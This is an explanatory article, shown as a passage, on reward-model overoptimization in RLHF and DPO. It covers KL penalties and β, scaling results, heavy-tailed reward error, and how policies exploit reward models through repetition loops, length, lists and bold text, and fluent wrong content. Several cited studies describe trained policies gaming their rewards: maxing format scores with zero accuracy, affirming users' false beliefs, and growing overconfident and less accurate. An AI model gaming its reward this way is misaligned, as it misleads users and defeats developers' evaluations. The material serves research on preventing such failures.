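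More preference data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data.

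Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a formula for the effect of data. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In this model, no policy with a KL of at most K, guided by M comparisons, can gain more than

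σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The policy can't do better than to find the best of those 2pM, and the maximum of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

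Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further drift can't improve quality. Each doubling of the data adds only about log 2 = 0.7 nats to the useful KL, and 500 times as much data adds 6.2 nats. This bound alone predicts that quality will plateau. For quality to fall, the reward model has to be confidently wrong about answers that the data don't cover, whereas an ideal one would give them an average score.

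Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for M. Because log M fit almost as well, the results are better evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The trend held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

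The experiments involved selecting among up to 8,192 answers from an unchanged policy, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and reweighting such answers as an ideal KL-penalized policy would. They did not include reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so the formula cannot be used directly to set a KL limit for PPO.

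Fresh data collected during training should help more than the same amount collected beforehand, because it covers the answers that the policy has started to give. If developers retrain the reward model k times during training, the curve from Gao and colleagues implies that the gold reward at a total distance d increases by b · d · log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. In the illustration, two rounds that each stop at their peak would gain 1.8 instead of 0.9. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds are too short.

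### Human ratings

All these curves measure quality with another model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published two years before Gao and colleagues' work, reports an equivalent curve based on human judgments. OpenAI trained summarization policies with PPO at different values of β, all against the same early version of its reward model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts.

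Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization. With more optimization, their approval fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with their preferences. OpenAI published samples from a policy that had reached a KL of 250 and describes them as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though still conveying the rough gist of the post.

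The policies in the main experiments, trained with β = 0.05, were far from that point. The larger reward model agreed with labelers 70% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised starting model and 62% of the time on pairs from the trained policy. Labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the pairs had probably just become harder to tell apart. The reward model was still about as reliable as another labeler.

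This also happens with metrics that aren't learned. The same work optimized ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

The most direct evidence about β comes from InstructGPT's sweep over its values. Human ratings were best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2. These runs also mixed in pretraining text, which also limits how much a model changes, but that alone evidently did not make up for a missing KL penalty.

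### What the penalty contributes

Gao and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty acts like early stopping, meaning that one could get the same policy by training without it and ending the run sooner. In one experiment, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied β and plotted gold reward against KL. A larger β made a run level off at a lower KL, but all the runs followed the same curve, so at any given KL the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty.

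The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given KL. This is expected, because the policy that maximizes reward minus β times KL has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL from the reference. The gold reward didn't rise too, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues therefore set β to zero in their other experiments. PPO's clipping, which restrains the policy implicitly, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they don't know. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

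The InstructGPT sweep, where a β of zero gave poor answers, can be consistent with this because it compares finished policies. By the end of training, a run without a penalty may have gone well past the peak, while a run at β = 2 has hardly left the start and a run at 0.01 or 0.02 has stopped near the top. All these runs could lie on the same curve, with β determining only where each policy ends up. If Gao and colleagues are right, the InstructGPT run at β = 0 would have been about as good as the others had OpenAI stopped it at the right moment.

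Stopping at the right moment is difficult in practice because developers need to know when quality peaks, and the proxy reward, the only score available without human ratings, is still rising at that point. A suitable KL penalty keeps the policy roughly where quality peaks for the rest of the run, so the exact stopping time matters less. Choosing β also requires human ratings, but a value that worked once is a reasonable first guess for the next similar run.

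The single curve also might not hold under human evaluation. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments was InstructGPT's reward model, the kind of model whose errors the KL penalty is supposed to limit. If an answer has a flaw that this model can't detect, its gold reward is unaffected. A KL penalty might therefore prevent flaws that people might notice, yet leave the gold reward unchanged. Having people compare penalized and unpenalized policies at the same KL would settle this, but nobody seems to have done it.

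Later work also shows that a KL value from one training setup means little in another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares ordinary KL-penalized training with a method that rewards varied output and uses no reference policy. With a well-tuned penalty, KL rose at first and then increased only slowly. Without a reference policy, KL grew roughly linearly for models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and neither collapsed right away. A 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same Pythia family overoptimized severely at similar KL values. Gao and colleagues also note that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior.

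### When rare errors are very large

In the cases so far, a larger β could prevent the damage, though with less improvement. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this isn't true for some kinds of error. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality (they call it utility) and X is the reward model's error. Whether a larger β can prevent the damage depends on how likely very large errors are under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

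A weak penalty is harmless if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, training raises each as if the other were absent, and average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. The normally distributed noise at the start of this section is an example.

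When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have a very high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference, yet no more real quality than the reference. One such policy puts a total probability of 10/t on answers that score above a high threshold t, and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. Those answers add at least about 10 points to the average reward. The KL is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increases. The table gives this KL for a heavy tail, where the reference scores above t with probability t⁻³, and for a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

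| Threshold t | How often the policy exploits the error | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | about 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | about 10 nats |

With the light tail, high scores are so rare that making them more common adds 10 nats of KL divergence whatever the value of t, but with the heavy tail, the added KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. The policy then matches the reference in all but one of every 100,000 answers, so its average quality is the same, while its average reward is 10 points higher. The same construction can raise the average reward by 1,000 points or a million. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

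Raising β doesn't help here because the KL it multiplies can be arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues think that adjusting β during training to hold the KL at a target would probably also produce no real improvement when error is heavy-tailed, since making the exploit more extreme raises the score more than making ordinary answers good. The problem also arises without a KL penalty. They prove, under slightly stronger assumptions, that keeping only answers that score above a high threshold has the same two outcomes: quality grows without limit if independent error is light-tailed, and stays at the reference's average if it is heavy-tailed.

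The theorem shows only that these policies exist. PPO would still have to find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing. A language model with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its reward scores can't be truly heavy-tailed, but the result still matters if they follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling 7B-alpha). They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on the Llama texts. The larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

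Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a search algorithm for token sequences that Starling scores as highly as possible. The best one scored only about 2.2, and its probability under the Llama model was around e^(−1340). A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy could gain much more while staying close to the reference. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and the two models are now old, but this evidence suggests that the catastrophic case is more a risk for future reward sources than a feature of ordinary RLHF. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI trading agent rewarded with financial returns, which are known to be heavy-tailed.

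Capping the reward rules out the catastrophe, and a different penalty may also do so. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that puts more weight on answers whose probability has risen sharply. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a policy's Rényi divergence from the reference also limits its proxy reward.

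Gao and colleagues' results and the human ratings both show quality falling, even though the first theorem seems to imply that a small β is safe if real reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues allow that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones, but they think it more likely that error and quality are not independent. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. All the distributions are light-tailed. But a middling answer with a large error is far more common than an excellent answer with an equally high score, so selecting for very high scores yields almost only middling answers, and average quality can't exceed 1.

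In that example, quality stops improving but does not fall. It falls if the features that produce large errors also make answers worse, as excessive length does in the earlier table. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real reward models have errors of this kind.

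## Exploiting the reward model with repetition, length and formatting

A reward model can overrate many kinds of text, but the same few exploits recur: stock phrases and loops, long answers, and heavy use of lists and bold type. Whether a policy adopts one depends on how much it raises the reward score and how many nats of KL divergence from the reference model it adds. Some exploits add a hundred times as much divergence as others, so a β that prevents one can barely penalize another.

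### What an exploit costs

If the reference model opens 5% of its answers with a bulleted list, a policy that always opens with a list and then continues as the reference model would has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats from it. At β = 0.02, the InstructGPT value, the KL penalty is 0.06 reward points.

Suppose the exploit is a meaningless string of 100 tokens. If the policy makes each token about 55 times as likely as the reference does, each token adds ln 55 ≈ 4 nats to the log-ratio between the two models, and the whole string adds 400. The resulting KL penalty is 8 reward points at β = 0.02, but only 0.4 at β = 0.001.

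The optimal policy uses an exploit about half the time when the exploit's score advantage over ordinary answers equals the KL penalty for using it. The table also gives that advantage as a preference probability under the Bradley-Terry model.

| β | Cost of the list | Preference needed | Cost of the gibberish | Preference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 57% | 40 | practically 100% |
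| 0.02 | 0.06 | 51.5% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 0.005 | 0.015 | 50.4% | 2 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 50.1% | 0.4 | 60% |

At β = 0.02, the policy gains from producing gibberish only if the reward model rates it almost certain to beat a normal answer, but it gains from using lists if the reward model prefers them even slightly. As β increases, the penalty therefore prevents gibberish well before it prevents stylistic exploits. β would have to be about 0.73, roughly 15 times the 0.05 common in PPO, to keep the policy from switching to lists until the reward model preferred them nine times out of ten. These figures assume unscaled rewards and a run that reaches its optimum.

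Stylistic exploits are also easy to learn. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that surface features survive when training compresses human preferences into one score, and that these features are easier to produce than better reasoning. A policy can add a list to any answer, but it can learn to solve a hard problem only if it already solves it sometimes.

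### Stock phrases and loops

The best-known degenerate outputs are eight summaries in the appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, written by the policy that reached a KL of 250. All eight contain the misspelled phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, and some form of the non-word "thoghtwise". Most end with an abusive demand for change and a plea for help. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. In the model's summary, he "stubbornly postponees" the hobby and wants to change this policy.

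The policy fitted every post into the same template, so the repetition is between summaries rather than within them. About two-thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, which may be why the template is a complaint about somebody's stubborn behavior.

At roughly 50 tokens per summary, a KL of 250 is 5 nats per token, slightly more than in the gibberish example. With the β of 0.05 that OpenAI used in its main runs, the KL penalty would have been 12.5 points. An ordinary KL penalty therefore prevents exploits like this template.

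The other form of repetition is looping within an answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes failed runs in which the text degenerates into nonsense or loops, usually between steps 50 and 150. The reward stays flat or rises and the KL rises, while the score from a separate language model acting as judge falls. Verma attributes this to a weak KL penalty combined with a shaped reward, which gives partial credit for features such as length, keywords or format. Degenerate text can have all of these. Verma recommends a β of at least 0.005, a direct penalty on repetition, and a penalty on overlong answers.

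This is one practitioner's experience, from runs on one or a few GPUs with rewards computed by programs, and the chapter doesn't include an experiment comparing values of β. The book also gives a lower minimum, 0.001, for preventing general drift from the reference. Still, the penalty calculation makes 0.005 look reasonable. If a programmed reward runs from 0 to 1 and gibberish adds 400 nats of KL, the penalty at β = 0.005 is 2 points, which exceeds any reward the gibberish could get. At 0.001 the penalty is only 0.4, so the reward can exceed it. Normalizing the rewards, as GRPO does, would shift these thresholds.

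Loops can incur a much smaller KL penalty than gibberish, however, because language models assign a high probability to repeated text continuing. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which deals with loops in text-recognition models, recounts an illustration from Holtzman and colleagues' *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, in which the probability of a repeated phrase grew with each new occurrence. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured the effect for whole sentences. In more than 90% of cases, a single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of generating it again, and the probability kept rising with further occurrences.

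For an illustration, take a ten-token phrase that the policy always writes ten times in a row. Suppose the reference would repeat it with probability 1% after the first occurrence, 10% after the second, 50% after the third, and 90% from then on. The nine repeats cost

ln 100 + ln 10 + ln 2 + 6 × ln(1/0.9) = 8.2 nats

At β = 0.02, this comes to a penalty of 0.16 points. If the probability had stayed at 1% throughout, the repeats would have added 41 nats, or 0.83 points. Most of the penalty comes from starting the loop, and each further repeat adds only about 0.1 nats. A reward model that favors long answers could easily give enough extra reward to offset that.

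The size of the KL penalty on a loop depends on the reference model. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between a model's tendency to loop and the amount of repetition in its training data. They greatly reduced looping by making the model ignore some of the repeated words during training. A reference model that is prone to loops provides little protection against them at any normal β. In the illustration, the penalty on the loop would be only 0.8 points even at β = 0.1, so it makes sense that Verma recommends penalizing repetition directly as well.

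### Length

Length is the most thoroughly measured exploit. It works because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores than their content deserves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested this by having labelers make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scored 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model before PPO and found a strong correlation between length and reward. The paper describes length as a confounder because annotators may lean toward longer answers, and longer answers may also contain more of what people want. The reward model therefore can't easily separate length from quality.

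A reward model can be much more biased toward length than the data it was trained on. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered at length, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with synthetic labels). The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward-model score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The paper also tracked individual training pairs over several epochs and found that the reward models' confidence stayed low on most of them. Their high-confidence predictions mostly favored the longer answer, whether those predictions were right or wrong.

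They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO at β = 0.04. To see how much of the improvement came from length alone, they also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

This reward is highest at a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the answers with those of the initial fine-tuned model.

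| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After PPO with reward model, β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After PPO with reward model, β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Win rate with reward model, β = 0.04 | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length-only reward, β = 0.04 | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate with length-only reward, β = 0 | 53% | 58% | 51% |

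The length formula did about as well as the reward models, although it doesn't take the content of an answer into account. Singhal and colleagues also compared scores before and after PPO among answers of similar length. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the initial answers were already close to the length limit.

The last row of the table shows that without the KL penalty, the length-only reward produced no significant improvement on WebGPT or RLCD, even though answers were much longer than with the penalty (167 tokens against 118 on WebGPT, and 163 against 98 on RLCD). Picking the longest of eight answers from the initial model didn't help on those datasets either, so the simulated annotators weren't just rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty stops the policy from reaching the target length with repetitive,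 pathological text, so the policy has to write more descriptive answers.

This is plausible, but the KL penalty on a loop falls as the loop repeats, so the penalty would probably discourage some kinds of padding much more than others. The evaluation may also have hidden some of the repetition, because Singhal and colleagues generated the test answers with a setting that makes repeated tokens less likely. The annotators were language models, which may favor longer answers.

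Tripling the KL coefficient β to 0.12 removed most of the growth in answer length on WebGPT but almost none on Stack or RLCD. It also made the models worse, and they won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with the standard PPO models. A preference for longer answers can't explain these losses on Stack and RLCD, where the two sets of answers were about equally long. At β = 0.12, length still accounted for most of the reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD, so the larger penalty mainly reduced the total amount of optimization instead of directing it toward better content. Values above 0.12 interfered with training.

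Length is hard to penalize through KL because a longer answer can add little divergence. Suppose that, once an answer has reached its usual length, the reference ends it with probability 25% after each further sentence. A policy that always writes five more sentences then adds 5 × ln(1/0.75) = 1.4 nats of KL, and the content of those sentences adds none if the policy writes them as the reference would have. The resulting penalty is 0.06 points at β = 0.04 and 0.17 at β = 0.12. In these experiments, PPO raised the average reward by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points, so a few more sentences could easily gain more reward than they lose to the penalty.

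Changing the preference data worked better in one case. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and these beat the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time. The same treatment left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and the RLCD reward model still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. The direction of the bias also depends on what people are judging. A reward model for harmlessness scored shorter answers slightly higher, and PPO against it did not increase length, though the outputs eventually looked strange in other ways.

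Answers can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to the reward model. DPO lengthens them too, without a separate reward model. In Verma's runs with programmed rewards, answers grew because the training code averaged the loss over tokens in a way that favored wordy correct answers over concise ones. Length rose between steps 100 and 200 while accuracy stayed flat. The recommended fix was to average within each answer first and to set a hard length limit as a safeguard. Raising β might limit the growth, but it would not correct the averaging.

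### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of each formatting feature by removing it from answers and leaving the rest unchanged. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each feature and recorded how often various judges preferred the formatted version. An unbiased judge would prefer it 50% of the time.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
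|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |

Bold text scores well with all four, but emojis help with some and hurt with others, so the formatting a policy learns will depend on its reward model. People like some formatting too, so not all of this is error. In human preference data, Zhang and colleagues found a weaker preference than GPT-4's for bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and did not find GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. The win rates don't show how large the score differences were, but at β = 0.02 a margin of 0.06 points is enough to make the list from the earlier example common.

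Very little data is enough to create a formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with the relevant formatting from a preference dataset, leaving 71,600 pairs, and then added pairs in which the formatted answer was always preferred.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74% | 66% |
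| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88% |

About 100 pairs were enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists. Most of the original data gave no evidence on whether lists were better, so little of it contradicted the new pairs.

When Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models against a reward model biased toward both lists and bold text, the policies learned to use more of both. PPO, with an initial β of 0.01, produced more of this formatting than ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1, as did an iterative form of DPO that collects fresh answers in each of three rounds. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the iterative version was about as biased as ordinary DPO trained on 60,000, and the bias kept growing in later rounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to fresh sampling, which lets the policy keep finding responses that the reward model scores highly.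 Because PPO and DPO use β differently, the comparison doesn't show how much of PPO's extra formatting came from its lower β.

The iterative runs also weakened the restraint by using the latest policy as the new reference in each round. At the optimum, each round applies the factor exp(r/β) again, so three rounds are equivalent to one round at a third of the β. If lists earn 0.1 points and β is 0.1, the share of answers with a list would rise from 5% to 13% after one round, 28% after two, and 51% after three. The KL measured within each round would stay small.

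Deleting all formatted answers from the preference data is a poor remedy. In one experiment, it removed 57% of the pairs and produced a less accurate reward model. Training the reward model to score quality and formatting separately, then discarding the formatting score, reduced the preferences for bold text and lists to 50.5% and 53% with little or no loss of accuracy.

Policies can also exploit formatting when the reward is programmed. If the program rewards format and correctness separately, the policy can learn only the format. Verma describes runs in which the format reward reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero. One way to prevent this is to give credit for format only when the answer is correct.

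### Fluent text with bad content

Because the KL penalty is much stronger against gibberish than against small changes, a policy can write natural text and still say the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues saw an extreme case by accident while training GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce whatever people rated lowest. They would normally have expected incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two sign flips evidently canceled out for the penalty, which still kept the policy near the reference.

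The resulting policy wrote fluent text that labelers would rate very low. Labelers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages, so the policy soon wrote only such passages, and nobody noticed until training had finished.

The reward was wrong about everything, which no choice of β could have fixed, but the accident shows that fluent output is not evidence of a sound reward. An answer's content often depends on a few early choices, and the rest follows naturally. If 2% of the reference model's answers would affirm a user's false belief, a policy can always affirm it and then continue as the reference would, with a KL divergence of only ln 50 = 3.9 nats, or a penalty of 0.08 points at β = 0.02.

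In a milder example from the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues' summarization policies mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Some labelers may have used copying as a quick check for accuracy. A reward model that learns this shortcut predicts its labelers' preferences correctly, and copied sentences are fluent, so the KL penalty does little to prevent them.

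### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Correcting the reward for each known bias is an alternative to changing β, but reducing one bias can strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

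Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show the same effect in a policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO at β = 0.02 against a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward, with four runs per setting.

| | No length penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
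| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty controlled length as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction had worked. Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF itself. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalizing length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favor confident answers anyway.

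The size of the correction relative to β probably matters too. At eight points per 100 tokens, removing one token gains 0.08 points, which at β = 0.02 offsets the KL penalty on 4 nats of drift. Dropping a ten-token caveat would offset the penalty on 40 nats. GRPO's normalization changes the scale of the reward, so these figures don't exactly match the training objective, but with a correction this large, the KL penalty has little influence on how the policy shortens its answers.

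Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal this problem, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, β and test results, but different reference policies. After training, the correction succeeds in one case. In another it succeeds but strengthens a second bias, in a third it strengthens a second bias without improving quality, and in the last it simply makes the policy worse.

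A fixed test can make a correction for length bias look more successful than it is. One published method, applied to five reward models, cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pool of answers to many prompts. But a policy has to choose between answers to the *same* prompt, and among those, four of the five models now gave longer answers lower scores. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Twelve of them trained or sampled a policy with the corrected reward and reported better quality in every setting, but none of the 30 measured enough other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

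## What a small β does in DPO

DPO doesn't sample text from the policy during training, so it never measures the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The loss penalizes a drift toward bad text only if the drift also changes the probabilities of answers in the dataset. A small β therefore causes harm differently in DPO than in PPO.

### How β enters the gradient

For one preference pair, let h be the gap between the two log-ratios:

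h = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βh), where σ(βh) is the predicted preference for y_w. For that prediction to reach 90%, the gap h must be 2.2/β, which is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries used in much of the evidence on DPO, preferred summaries average 38 tokens and rejected ones 35. Spread evenly over those 73 tokens, 22 nats is 0.3 nats per token, while 220 nats is 3 nats per token, which changes each token's probability by a factor of about 20.

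Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which a training step moves the policy:

β · σ(−βh) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))

The factor β · σ(−βh) is the pair's weight. It starts at β/2, when the policy equals the reference, and shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident.

| Gap h (nats) | Prediction at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Prediction at β = 0.01 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
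| 0 | 50% | 0.050 | 50% | 0.0050 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.010 | 55% | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.0007 | 62% | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.000005 | 73% | 0.0027 |
| 220 | nearly 100% | about 0 | 90% | 0.0010 |

At β = 0.1, a pair has almost no influence on training once its gap passes 50 nats. At β = 0.01, a pair with a 50-nat gap still has three quarters of its initial weight, so training keeps widening the gap. This decline in weight is the only thing that restrains DPO.

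The table also shows that a smaller β starts with a smaller gradient. With plain gradient descent, the run at β = 0.01 would therefore start ten times more slowly, and for a single pair it would need about 100 times as many steps to reach 90% confidence. But language models usually train with optimizers such as Adam or RMSProp, which cancel most of any constant factor by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradient. The two runs then start at about the same speed, and only the one at β = 0.1 slows down.

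How much of the 220 nats a run covers then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The fullest set of experiments on β in DPO comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used RMSProp with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for one pass over 92,000 pairs, about 720 updates. With three passes at the same settings, a small-β run would move roughly three times as far, while a large-β run would mostly have stopped moving.

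Below some point, lowering β further hardly matters. When βh is small for every pair, all the weights are close to β/2, and the optimizer cancels the shared factor of β. Training then raises preferred answers and lowers rejected ones without slowing down, so runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.0001 should look nearly the same until the gaps reach hundreds of nats.

### Labels without disagreement

If 90% of people prefer one answer and the data include the other 10%, the DPO loss is lowest at h = 2.2/β. If the gap h grows further, the loss on the dissenting labels rises faster than the loss on the others falls. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair. With no dissenting label, −log σ(βh) keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β. The loss then has no finite optimum, and the best attainable policy gives the rejected answer a probability of zero.

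Azar and colleagues made this criticism in 2023, when they proposed IPO as an alternative. According to Rafailov and colleagues' summary, the sigmoid in DPO's loss always rewards a larger gap, so DPO does not effectively enforce the KL constraint it was derived from. IPO uses a squared error instead. In the form Rafailov and colleagues used, the loss is (βh − 1)², which is smallest when h = 1/β. That is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. Increasing h beyond 1/β raises the loss, so β sets a definite stopping point.

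A separate reward model has the same weakness in principle, because fitting undisputed labels perfectly would require infinite score differences. In practice, developers stop training early (Ivison and colleagues trained their reward models for one pass over the data), so the scores stay finite. PPO then balances those scores against the KL penalty. DPO has no second stage in which a penalty could make up for overconfidence in the first.

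The criticism is about the optimum, and real runs end long before reaching it. Rafailov and colleagues found that β clearly affected the final KL with DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC. At the same β, IPO generally ended at a lower KL and was less prone to overoptimization, as Azar and colleagues would predict. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, which is harder to explain if the missing optimum is DPO's main problem, since SLiC also stops widening a pair's gap once it reaches 1/β, where its loss becomes zero.

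IPO's restraint can also reduce performance. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark results, taken from earlier work, in which DPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a strong baseline. With Llama 3 (8B), the length-corrected win rates were 40.3% for DPO and 35.6% for IPO. With Mistral (7B), they were 26.8% and 20.3%.

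### Where the probability goes

A target for h doesn't determine how the probability of either answer changes. A gap of 22 nats could mean that the preferred answer has become 2 nats more likely and the rejected one 20 nats less likely, or that the preferred answer has become 30 nats less likely and the rejected one 52. The loss is identical in both cases. Researchers call the second outcome, in which preferred answers lose probability during training, likelihood displacement. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers must gain the lost probability, and the data contain no comparisons that involve them.

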